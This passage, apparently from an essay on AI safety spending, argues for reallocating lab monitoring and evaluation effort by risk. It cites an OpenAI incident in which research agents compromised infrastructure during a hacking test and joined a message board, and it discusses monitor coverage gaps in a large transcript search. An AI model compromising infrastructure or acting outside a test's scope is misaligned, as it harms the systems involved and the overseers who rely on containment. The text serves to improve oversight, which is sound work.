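In another example, OpenAI's research runs lacked protections that the company had already built for its customers. OpenAI tested some of them after the incident and found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked. OpenAI had already paid to develop these protections, so extending them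 to more internal work would probably have been cheap.

These figures need some caution because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and tested the protections on an incident it already understood. A lab also can't measure a model's full hacking ability with every safeguard on. But it could use the reviewing model to stop actions outside the test while letting the tested model hack its assigned target.

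Labs in this position are below the curve of the best attainable results, and moving money could help them more than adding it. To decide where to move it, a lab could copy the medical studies and predict the risk of each agent run from what it knows in advance, such as whether the run has internet access, which safeguards are off and how hard the task is. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. The lab would then audit a random sample from each risk group and compare the rate of violations found with the amount of monitoring the group now gets. If 1 in 50 high-risk runs contains a serious violation, compared with 1 in 10,000 low-risk runs, and most of the monitoring covers the low-risk runs, the lab should shift monitoring to the high-risk ones.

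Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts used a simple version of such a ranking. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. Anthropic could have checked the remaining 472 million by having Claude read a random sample. But if Claude had read 30,000 and found no violations, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 violations. A modest sample can't prove that such a large low-risk group is safe, but it can reveal a common problem that the first scan wasn't designed to find.

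### The yield of an evaluation

Labs could also compute a yield for each evaluation, defined as the share of runs that changed a decision, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or removing an unneeded one. This definition counts decisions because an evaluation prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. The figures below are invented.

| Evaluation | Runs in a year | Cost per run | Decisions changed | Yield | Cost per changed decision |
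|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of refusals that models nearly always pass | 200 | $5,000 | 1 | 0.5 percent | $1,000,000 |
| Test of help with biological weapons | 20 | $100,000 | 2 | 10 percent | $1,000,000 |
| Red teaming of new agent tools | 10 | $60,000 | 4 | 40 percent | $150,000 |
| Audit of an internal system nobody had examined | 5 | $40,000 | 2 | 40 percent | $100,000 |

Over the year, the lab spends $3.8 million and changes nine decisions, an average of about $420,000 each, but there is a tenfold difference between the best and the worst use of the money. Yield alone would also be misleading, because the biological test has 20 times the yield of the refusal test but costs 20 times as much per run.

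To decide what to cut, the lab should separate the first run on a new model from the repeats. Suppose that 20 of the 200 refusal tests were on major new models and 180 were on minor updates, and that the only changed decision came from the first group. With no changes in 180 runs, the true yield of the repeats is probably below 3/180, or 1.7 percent, so each changed decision would probably cost at least $300,000. The red teaming looks like a better use of the money, but with 4 changes in 10 runs, its cost per changed decision could be anywhere from about $80,000 to $490,000. A sensible lab would therefore move only part of the money to red teaming and count again the next year. The yield of the audits should fall over time, as the lab works through the systems it had neglected.

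Staff who run an evaluation will naturally say that it informed the decision, so before each run the lab should write down what it would do without the result, then compare that with what it does afterwards. It should also check later whether any change was right, because an evaluation that often delays safe models has a high yield by this definition but does more harm than good.

A test that rarely changes a decision can still be worth its cost. If one changed decision about biological weapons prevents a thousand times as much harm as one about refusals, the biological test is by far the better value in the table, although both tests cost the same per changed decision. Developers who know that a test is coming may also fix problems in advance. The lab would then record no changed decisions, and it could measure the test's value only by dropping it for some randomly chosen updates and auditing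 those updates in another way.
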